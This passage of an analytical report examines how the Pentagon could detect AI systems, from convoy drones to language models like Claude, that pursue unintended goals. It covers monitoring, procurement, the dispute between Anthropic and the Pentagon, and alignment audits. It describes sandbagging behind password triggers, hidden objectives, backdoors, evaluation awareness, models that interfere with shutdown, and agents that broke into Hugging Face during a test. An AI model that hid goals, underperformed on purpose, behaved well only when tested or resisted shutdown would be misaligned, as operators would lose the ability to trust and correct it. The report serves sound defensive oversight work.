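$$\sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} = 0.6\ln\frac{0.9}{0.3} - 0.6\ln\frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 1.8.$$

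Analysts often treat any value above 0.25 as a large shift, so this alarm would sound. It would also sound for a drone that was faithfully guarding the trucks, because the sky is equally empty in both cases.

To detect a goal that was wrong from the start, the monitor has to compare behavior or results with what the users want:

| What the monitor checks | Hunting drone | Drone that spares scouts |
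|---|---|---|
| Whether each image resembles the training data | No alarm | No alarm |
| How often each kind of image appears | Alarm, but also for a sound drone | Probably no alarm |
| Whether responses to recorded scenes have changed | No alarm | No alarm |
| Distance from the lead truck | Alarm | No alarm |
| Attackers and truck losses per convoy | Alarm after losses | Possible alarm after hundreds of trips |

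Official descriptions of monitoring mostly concern performance and changing data. HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions* quotes GAO as writing in 2022 that the military must monitor deployed AI continuously so that new data don't harm its performance. GAO says the purpose of monitoring in its AI accountability framework is to ensure "reliability and relevance over time". A program office could satisfy both descriptions with the first three rows of the table.

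Logs can fill some of the gaps, but analysts have to choose which parts to review. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 432,000 during a four-hour escort. If analysts review only the moments when the drone fired, they may see only competent interceptions. Suppose they instead divide the escort into 48 five-minute segments and pick one at random. The hunting drone leaves the trucks after 15 minutes, so it will be away from them in 45 of the 48 segments. A single random check would therefore catch it about 94 percent of the time, provided that the log includes the drone's position and the analyst looks at it.

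Restoring an earlier version works well against a bad update or poisoned data, because engineers can undo the change without fully understanding it. It may do nothing for the hunting drone, because if every version trained on ten-minute missions full of attackers, the earlier one probably hunts too.

### When an operator could act in time

An operator can prevent harm only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

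Suppose the hunting drone flies away at 30 meters per second and the soldier's radio reaches 5 kilometers. The soldier has about 167 seconds to call it back. A soldier who looks at the screen once every ten minutes has about a 28 percent chance of looking during that time. An alarm that sounds when the drone is one kilometer away leaves about 133 seconds, which is plenty of time if the soldier believes the alarm.

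People don't always weigh such signals well. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system over one's own judgment or other evidence, and it includes overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had learned in Army training to trust the system, and their main evidence for checking the computer's classification came from the same computer.

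In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, warning people about possible cues did not by itself lower their median rating of the faulty classifiers. The participants were deciding whether to recommend a product, not supervising a weapon under time pressure, so the result is only indirect evidence about automation bias. But it suggests that telling soldiers to stay alert may not help much unless they also have something specific to check.

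Distrusting a system can be as dangerous as trusting it too much. Training to doubt the machine would have been wrong for the crew of the *Vincennes*, whose combat system correctly showed that the airliner they shot down was climbing.

False alarms make it harder to get this balance right. Suppose a drone does something seriously unintended on one mission in a thousand. An alarm catches 95 percent of those missions, but it also sounds on 5 percent of normal ones. The probability that a given alarm is real is

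$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 1.9\%.$$

A soldier who ignores every alarm will be correct about 98 percent of the time. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) quotes Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who argues that troops need to understand a system's limits and not default to its judgment. That understanding has to come from testing, so if no test included a quiet mission, the soldier's training can't cover what the drone does on one.

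Operators are therefore most likely to succeed when the harm develops slowly and they have evidence that doesn't come from the system they supervise. A truck driver who can look up and see that the drone has gone is in a better position than a commander whose AI planner writes its own progress reports. Someone must also have clear authority to switch the system off. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon said the Pentagon often struggles with "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

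### What GAO found in October 2026

The principles were issued as a memorandum. A second memorandum in May 2021 reaffirmed them and set out six "tenets" for responsible AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. A 2022 plan then listed 64 lines of effort for carrying them out. DSIAC's *U.S. Department of Defense Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* lists the tenets as governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem and the AI workforce. Alissa Czyz, the director of GAO's review, told reporters that the Pentagon had signaled it should implement the tenets but had not made them a formal instruction.

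GAO surveyed ten officials, each answering for a different part of the Pentagon, including the military services and several defense agencies. Their projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding, and three did not know. Four projects had requirements that were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports this more strongly, as meaning that none of those projects' requirements matched.

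Six of the ten projects had identified risks in operational use. The other four may have been low-risk, or nobody may have looked hard enough for risks.

The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. GAO cautioned against generalizing from only ten of them. The answers date from the summer of 2025, although GAO updated its project descriptions through March 2026. All ten organizations had taken at least one step on governance, and nine had set up or started setting up oversight bodies.

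The staffing figures apply to the whole department. GAO reports that the Responsible AI Division is supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. In February 2026, seven of its ten authorized posts were empty. By April, about four years after the plan appeared, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete. The council where parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four of the organizations told GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they ran into during that gap.

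GAO recommended that the Pentagon adopt a charter specifying the council's duties and how often it meets, and that it address the staffing shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. But officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring, and the department had made neither change by October 22, according to KJZZ.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first. In a speech that month, he said the danger of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment". He had just complained about slow staffing and committee cycles, so he may have meant agreement within the bureaucracy rather than the goals of AI systems. The strategy also directs the department to measure how new AI affects the mission. If program offices measure results such as trucks lost, they could get better evidence of whether a system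 has the wrong goals than they would from another check on image quality.

### Limiting harm without a diagnosis

The best case for "governable" is that a shutdown, like a runtime monitor, works whatever the cause. Suppose $N$ systems have the same fault, each can do at most $h$ units of harm per hour, and operators switch them all off after $t$ hours. The total harm is then at most

$$N \times h \times t.$$

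The formula has no term for why the systems went wrong. Commanders can lower the limit by fielding fewer systems, giving each one less authority or stopping them sooner.

Staged authority uses all three factors. A unit might first let the drone only warn of attackers, then propose targets, then fire with permission, and finally fire on its own near the trucks. Suppose a fault shows itself on one mission in 50. If five drones each fly 20 missions at the first stage, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

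$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%,$$

and the expected number of bad missions is two. With 500 drones flying the same schedule, it would be 200.

The early stages must resemble the later ones for this to work. If the first five drones fly only short escorts under constant attack, they will earn more authority without facing a lull. A planner that can recognize a trial stage might also behave well until it has more authority. In some experiments, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Engineers can make interference harder by putting the cutoff in a separate circuit that the AI system can't control.

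A circuit like that could also disarm a drone that flies out of radio range. The drone would need a fresh signal from the convoy every minute. Without one, the circuit would lock its weapon and a simple autopilot would fly it home. This would limit how long the hunting drone could hunt on its own. But an enemy who jammed the signal would disarm every drone in the convoy, including those working properly, so the commander would have to decide how many minutes a drone could go without a signal before its weapon locked.

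## Buying general-purpose language models for defense

The Pentagon can tell a drone contractor what to reward in training, and it can test the finished drone on one kind of mission. It has much less influence over a general-purpose language model, because the developer has chosen what to reward before a military buyer sees the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models mainly for civilian customers. They first train a model to predict text, then use feedback to train it to give useful answers, carry out long tasks and refuse certain requests.

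If the training feedback favored confident answers, the model may sound confident about a target it can barely make out. The buyer can add instructions or some further training, but the old tendency may persist, as it did in Brown and Young's maze agents.

The buyer may also lack the records that would explain such a tendency. An inspector could learn from the convoy drone's training record that it had never encountered a quiet sky in training. But developers of commercial models usually keep their training data and rewards secret, and often withhold the trained weights (the numbers that make up the network) too. The Pentagon's AI test manual helps testers obtain such material for other systems, but it excludes generative AI. Developers run their own alignment tests, but a buyer who relies on them is trusting the seller.

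A general-purpose model also has no single mission to test against. The same model may summarize a contract in the morning and rank targets in the afternoon, and good behavior in one job is weak evidence of good behavior in the other. Suppose 100 offices use one model for different jobs, and testers run 60 trials of each job. If all 6,000 trials go well, the testers can conclude only that the model probably misbehaves in fewer than about 5 percent of cases in any given job. If the developer releases four versions a year, the testers need 24,000 trials a year to maintain that level of assurance.

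Testers can't carry old results over to a new version of a model, because the developer may have changed the training data or the rewards. They can run both versions on the same recorded tasks and study the answers that differ, which takes much less work than starting again. But this comparison won't reveal a fault that both versions share.

### What the software rules tell a program office

The Pentagon buys most custom software, including tools built around commercial models, through its Software Acquisition Pathway. In the planning phase, a program office writes strategies for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software. In the execution phase, developers deliver a first usable version and then update it often.

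Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed an imaginary AI program and an ordinary software program through the planning phase. At each document and decision, they checked whether the rules specified what the program office should do. The rules consistently covered cybersecurity and modular design, but gave weak or no guidance on managing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain it and handling drift. Other Pentagon documents fill some of these gaps, but program offices have to find and interpret those documents on their own.

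Lugo and Davis studied written rules, so a careful program office may do better than their study suggests. They also describe an AI bill of materials, a list of the datasets and settings used to train a model. A tester could use this list to look for situations missing from the training data. The buyer of a commercial model would have to get the developer to supply it.

### From a study group to target lists

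In August 2023 the Pentagon set up a task force to study the potential uses and risks of generative AI. In 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, as Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees Versions of FY 2026 NDAA* describes. That December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its three million personnel, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

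Millions of users will find faults that testers miss. Suppose three million people each send one request a day, and the model does something harmful in one request out of 100,000. The model would then give about 30 harmful responses a day. Testers who tried 10,000 requests before launch would have had about a 90 percent chance of seeing none.

The US military soon also used language models for targeting. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model, Claude, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analyzes satellite images, drone footage and other military data. The military confirmed using advanced AI tools and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*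 (2026).

Intelligence officials want to use Maven to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If a person spent five minutes checking each one, about 83 people would have to be checking at all times. They would also need evidence from outside Maven, or they would be checking its decisions against its own output.

The public test results don't show how good the recommendations are. In Army evaluations in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures predate the Iran campaign, and they measure Maven's ability to recognize objects, not what a language model favors when it ranks targets.

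Suppose engineers tuned a ranking model on the suggestions that officers had approved. The model might learn to put the most important targets first, or the ones that officers approve most readily. The number of approved targets would be high in both cases. Analysts who hadn't seen the model's ranking could test which it had learned by ranking a random sample of targets by importance and comparing their ranking with the model's.

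If testers found a problem, they would still have to work out whether it came from Claude, Palantir's software or the military's data. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the Army. Toh (2025) argues in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that this arrangement discourages the military from building the expertise to understand such a system's risks.

In January 2026, the Pentagon made Agent Network, its program for AI agents that assist commanders, one of seven priority projects. On May 1, it increased the number of leading AI developers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Testers can now give several models the same problem and look closely where the answers differ. But if each company releases a new model every three months, testers will have 32 versions a year to evaluate, and War on the Rocks found no matching growth in the Pentagon's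 capacity to evaluate them.

### Thirty days from release to use

The policy behind this pace is a strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, he directs the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with vendors for the military to get the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Meeting that deadline will be "a primary procurement criterion" for future models, so a company that wanted two months for outside testing could lose business to one that didn't.

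Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas in which officials must eliminate "blockers". He created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. Most of the Pentagon's detailed testing rules, including the AI test manual, are its own policies, so the board could presumably waive them. It can't waive the operational testing that Congress requires for the largest weapons programs.

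The strategy's best-known sentence is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". As in his speech that month, it is unclear whether Hegseth used "alignment" to refer to the goals of AI systems, but testers get less time under either meaning.

He argues that military AI is a race, and that troops with old models will lose to an enemy with new ones. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thinks the Pentagon has historically used too little AI. Keeping an old model isn't necessarily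 safer, since a newer one may make fewer mistakes or behave better.

Whether speed is worth the risk depends on quantities that Hegseth doesn't estimate. Suppose extra testing takes $d$ days and each day without the new model costs $c$ in military value. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has a serious fault, $q$ the probability that the extra testing would find it, and $H$ the harm that finding it would prevent. Leaving out the cost of the tests, immediate use is better when

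$$c\,d > p\,q\,H.$$

The Pentagon's case is strongest when $q$ is small, because waiting for a test that can't find the fault gains nothing. If a model has a wrong goal that shows only in conditions nobody tests, 60 days of the usual trials may be no better than 30. But $q$ depends on which tests people run, and the critics' case for waiting is much stronger if the extra time goes to tests that could expose a wrong goal. $H$ also depends on the job. It makes little sense to set the same deadline for a model that summarizes travel policy, where a mistake does little damage, and one that draws up target lists, where a mistake can kill civilians.

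Hegseth expects the department to learn by giving AI to operators and collecting feedback "within days not years". Operators will quickly notice if a model crashes or invents a regulation, but they are much less likely to notice if it slightly favors targets that their commander readily approves.

The strategy also says that future funding will depend mainly on how much each system affects the mission and how much people use it. Usage is easier to measure than effect on the mission, and easier to inflate, because an office can raise it by running routine memos through a chatbot. Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a budget review, which gives offices another reason to raise usage.

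War on the Rocks agrees that many of the old barriers should have been removed. Security authorization alone can take 12 to 18 months, long enough for a developer on a three-month schedule to release four to six new models. But it objects that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to test what it now buys so quickly. The office responsible for AI assurance began developing clearer test procedures in the spring of 2026 and then lost staff, and the operational test office had already lost about half of its people. The department therefore relies on benchmarks that vendors provide. President Trump's June memorandum on national security AI called for reliable and controllable systems, but it repeated the one-month deadline and didn't assign or fund an office to check the systems.

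According to the article, rushed testing can also slow adoption, because operators stop using a system if they don't know when it fails. The Pentagon has missed its own July deadline for showing what its priority AI projects could do.

### Whose intentions should Claude follow?

A goal failure occurs when an AI system departs from what its developers or users intended. This definition is unclear when developers and users want different things, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did in early 2026.

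Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Axios reports in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic said that Claude was not ready for safe use in either role, while the Pentagon said that it, and not a private company, must decide which functions are safe.

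The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for the two barred purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore largely about who sets the limits. If an officer asked Claude to run a drone that chooses and attacks targets by itself, and Claude refused, Anthropic would see a model doing what its developer intended, while the Pentagon would see a supplier blocking a lawful mission. A tester could record the refusal but couldn't score it as a pass or a failure until someone decided whether the model should follow Anthropic's intentions or the Pentagon's.

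On February 27, Trump and Hegseth announced they were designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal label for suppliers who might tamper with government technology. Hegseth issued a formal determination on March 3, and his chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

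The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August. The judge called the government's supporting record "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The judge also found that the law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, didn't cover a company that enforces limits in its contract in good faith. Axios expected the government to appeal.

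On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" the design or operation of a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the question depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only subversive or deceptive manipulation. The Pentagon's spokesman said the ruling "completely validates" its position, while Anthropic said it "respectfully disagrees".

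On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed three similar decisions since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for the department.

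The majority assessed Claude much as a security tester assesses a chip, by what a supplier's change does rather than why the supplier made it. Anthropic had announced its restrictions, and anyone can see a refusal. Testers would have more trouble detecting a model that accepted an unwelcome task and did it badly without saying so. They could check for this by giving a model the same images and question twice, once for a purpose the developer allows and once for a purpose the developer bars, and comparing the accuracy.

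Hegseth's strategy requires "any lawful use" language in new AI contracts. That language binds the company but doesn't change what the model has learned, so the model could still refuse a task or pursue a goal nobody chose.

Seventeen former national security officials backed Anthropic in an October brief, warning that developers may stop building safeguards if the Pentagon can give them the same label for any safeguard it dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). In November, a think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). War on the Rocks acknowledges real problems with letting companies make such policy but argues that the Pentagon's thin testing weakens its claim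 to be the only judge. Trump's memorandum also directs the government to end contracts with companies that limit how it uses their models. If buyers favor models with fewer built-in limits, the Pentagon's own tests will have to catch more problems.

### What Congress has required

Congress sets defense policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. Section 1533 of the act for 2026 comes closest to requiring independent tests of purchased models. It orders the Pentagon to form a team and write a standard framework for assessing AI models (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The framework must cover performance, testing procedures, ethical principles, security and documentation of how developers built the model. The documentation could help most in detecting a wrong goal, if the team insists on seeing the training data and rewards.

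The Pentagon had until June 1, 2026, to form the team and has until June 1, 2027, to finish the framework. It must assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, a model released in January 2026 should have been in use by February, almost two years before the assessment deadline. Its developer will probably have replaced it several times by then.

Congress set no minimum standard for models. It also defined a major system as one with at least 500 Pentagon users a year, so a tool that helps 200 officers rank targets could be exempt from the mandatory assessment. But because the assessment is required by law, the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive it.

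Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to prepare for more advanced AI, up to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). The committee must write a policy for evaluating and governing these systems, including safeguards that preserve human decision-making. It has no staff or budget of its own. Its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027, and the committee ends in December 2027. The Pentagon was supposed to set it up by April 1, 2026, but as of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that it had. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the committee may be working in private. Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans.

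Two other provisions in the 2026 act affect assurance. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days, and explain why, when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. Section 1532 bans AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from several countries, including China and Russia, though the Secretary can grant exceptions (Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). The ban reduces the risk of a planted backdoor, but an American model can still learn a wrong goal by accident.

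In late November 2026, Congress was still negotiating the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. A House draft from May would set up a framework for deploying new models quickly, as summarized in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would also require new rules on approval, testing and audits for AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force. Those rules could close the gap in the 2023 directive for AI planners that only suggest targets.

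The same draft would create a program for reporting and analyzing AI incidents across the department. If several units reported that a model kept favoring the same doubtful kind of target, analysts might see a pattern that no single unit could. But someone in each unit would first have to recognize the recommendation as an incident.

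## Tests built to find hidden goals

An alignment audit is a structured search for hidden or unintended goals in a model. Auditors can question the model, search its training data or study its internal workings. To measure how well audits work, researchers plant a goal in a model and test whether people who haven't been told the goal can find it.

A 2024 experiment showed why developers need such a search. CNAS notes that Anthropic researchers put backdoors in language models, and the backdoors survived even adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behavior and train the model against them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since built probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to detect when such a model defects. CNAS also describes later work on models that had learned to reward hack.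 After standard safety training, they behaved well on prompts like those in the training but remained misaligned on other tasks.

### Four teams and one planted objective

In 2025 Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders used to train language models. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught the model that these graders had 52 biases, all invented, such as favoring recipes with chocolate even when it did not belong. They then trained the model to hide its objective when asked about it.

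Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

The model had learned to hide its objective when answering as an assistant, but not when writing the user's side of the conversation. When researchers had it write the user's next message, it sometimes revealed the objective. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Some of these parts were linked to the objective and became active even on innocent questions.

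The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) partly answers this by finding that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to success when AI agents attempted the same exercise. A single agent found the objective in only 13 percent of attempts, and it tended to fixate on early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. Anthropic also describes an open replication of the model that withstood attempts to expose its hidden objective through prompts alone.

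A military buyer who can only send prompts to a commercial model is in the fourth team's position.

### Models that hide what they can do

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder exercise on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming to hide an ability. Before connecting a model to a network, for example, a defense agency might want to know whether the model can carry out cyberattacks. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five language models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest. The red team could also give any model harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

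The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models, and classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called all five honest.

Training on a single worked example from the right test restored the full performance of every sandbagger. But training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging, even where it isn't reliable for detection.

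Their result also makes it harder to diagnose the hunting drone by briefly retraining it on quiet missions. Quick improvement was supposed to show that the drone already knew how to stay with the trucks, but a drone that lacked practice might improve just as fast. Examples from other tests failed to restore the sandbaggers' performance, so engineers might have to suspect quiet missions before they could choose the right retraining.

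The red team directly trained the models to underperform, as a malicious developer might, which may make them harder to detect than models that learn to sandbag by accident. But a password is simpler than a strategy that a model works out for itself, so it may be easier to detect. Even counting a trial round, the exercise used only ten models and one blue team, so it can't establish an error rate.

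### What AuditBench measured

AuditBench contains many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviors, from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each one in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced

$$14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56 \text{ models}.$$

An AI investigator, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each of them 16 times with each set of tools. It could offer ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the results:

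| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus many prepared openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus many prompts that make the model write as the user | 53.2% |
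| Conversation, plus many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second AI model prepared the material. Without that help, the investigator did no better with the same techniques than with conversation alone, partly because it often didn't use them. Honesty steering harmed the investigation because models admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

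Tools that examined a model's internal activity never matched the best prompting tools, which seems to contradict the 2025 exercise. The models' training may explain some of the difference. The internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group, which had learned its behavior from written descriptions, but they lowered it slightly on models trained more heavily against confessing. The average success rate across all tools ranged from 51.3 percent on the easiest group to 22.2 percent on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group most resembles the models auditors will face in future.

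A stronger investigator might do better. But every model in AuditBench had a planted behavior, so the results don't show how often an audit would report a hidden behavior in a model that has none. The investigator also failed in some cases where it had the evidence. In one, the hidden behavior was cheating on programming tests, and a tool pointed to the format of such tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Checking a guess was easier than thinking of the right one. Similarly, if somebody suspects that a drone has learned to attack anything orange, testers can easily check by flying a gray attacker at it.

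Average scores can also hide a fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) describes a test of five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. A human auditor who read some of the most suspicious ones correctly classified all five models within two hours. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores pointed to only one saboteur, because thousands of transcripts with milder problems obscured the clear cases of sabotage. This was an easy case, since the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, but an operational tester who received only the average scores would still have missed two of the three.

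### Models that recognize a test

These exercises provide little evidence about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. Treutlein and colleagues leave for future work the study of saboteurs that reliably spot a test, though one of their saboteurs did reason that a situation might be a test and that good behavior could earn it more autonomy.

CNAS reports that on some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. In an experimental OpenAI training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

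In September 2026, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues published newer measurements for 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They asked each model whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. Of the 746 records, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. They scored the models by ROC-AUC, the measure that the TrojAI program used for its trojan detectors. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of the three developers of closed models scored highest in its family, with 0.83 for OpenAI, 0.87 for Google and 0.89 for Anthropic.

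A model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily consider the possibility unprompted, or behave differently if it does. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice by themselves, if the models answer honestly. The scores also depend on which model wrote the record being judged. Some models' writing looked more like real use to every judge, and differences between the writing models accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in judgments.

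Counting a model's remarks about tests has the opposite weakness, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models with public weights. In each model, a probe could distinguish test prompts from real conversations, with a best score above 0.7, yet at least 93.9 percent of the model's answers gave no sign of awareness. The probe may have picked up some differences in subject or style, since the test prompts and the conversations came from different collections. But when the researchers pushed the models' internal activity toward the "test" side, the models mentioned tests more often.

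Evaluation awareness can make a test result misleadingly good. Let $m$ be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it takes a situation to be real, and let $s$ be the share of test runs in which it recognizes the test and behaves well. Testers will observe a rate of

$$m(1 - s).$$

If $m$ is 5 percent and $s$ is 80 percent, testers will see misbehavior in only 1 percent of runs, so the model will pass a test that allows 2 percent. Testers could correct for this if they knew $s$, but mentions of testing in the model's output give only a rough estimate of it. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output referred so often to being tested.

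### Making tests harder to recognize

Researchers can suppress the internal activity linked to evaluation awareness and rerun the test. When Anthropic did this to Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more, according to CNAS, which suggests the original results were too favorable. The method requires access to the network's internals and can damage the model. In Heidari's experiments, strong steering made one model return empty answers.

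Testers can also take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues had models replace up to nine messages this way and then judge the altered records, but the judgments still differed depending on which model had written the original. They recommend measuring how easily models recognize each test and reporting that figure with the result. Three leading models usually identified several well-known benchmarks as tests.

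CNAS wants the government to build test environments that closely imitate national security systems, much as cyber ranges imitate computer networks. It says researchers have done little to find out whether a military setting makes misaligned behavior more likely.

The Pentagon has an advantage here because it can run exercises with real units, maps and sensor feeds. But units often label exercise messages so nobody mistakes them for real orders, and a language model planning a convoy's defense can read the label. If testers remove the label from the model's copy, they must make sure that none of the model's orders reach a unit that might act on them.

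### Two events from 2026

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. This is good evidence that a developer can find unwanted behavior before release and shelve a launch because of it. But OpenAI ran the tests and judged the results itself, and a model that openly exceeds its authority is easier to catch than one that hides a goal.

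The events of July are less encouraging. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, which looks more like specification gaming than pursuing a lasting hidden goal.

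This happened while the agents were in a test, so the test itself caused the harm, and the developer recognized its agents' role only afterward. A military laboratory that audits a capable agent would therefore need the kind of monitoring and containment it would use for a fielded system.

### Where these tests could enter military testing

In October 2025 Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for scheming, published a proposal for adding such tests to the existing process. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, start from the Pentagon's principles that AI should be reliable and governable. To assess reliability, they would test whether a model does any of the following:

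- disables the means of overseeing it
- copies itself elsewhere
- underperforms on purpose
- sabotages a task
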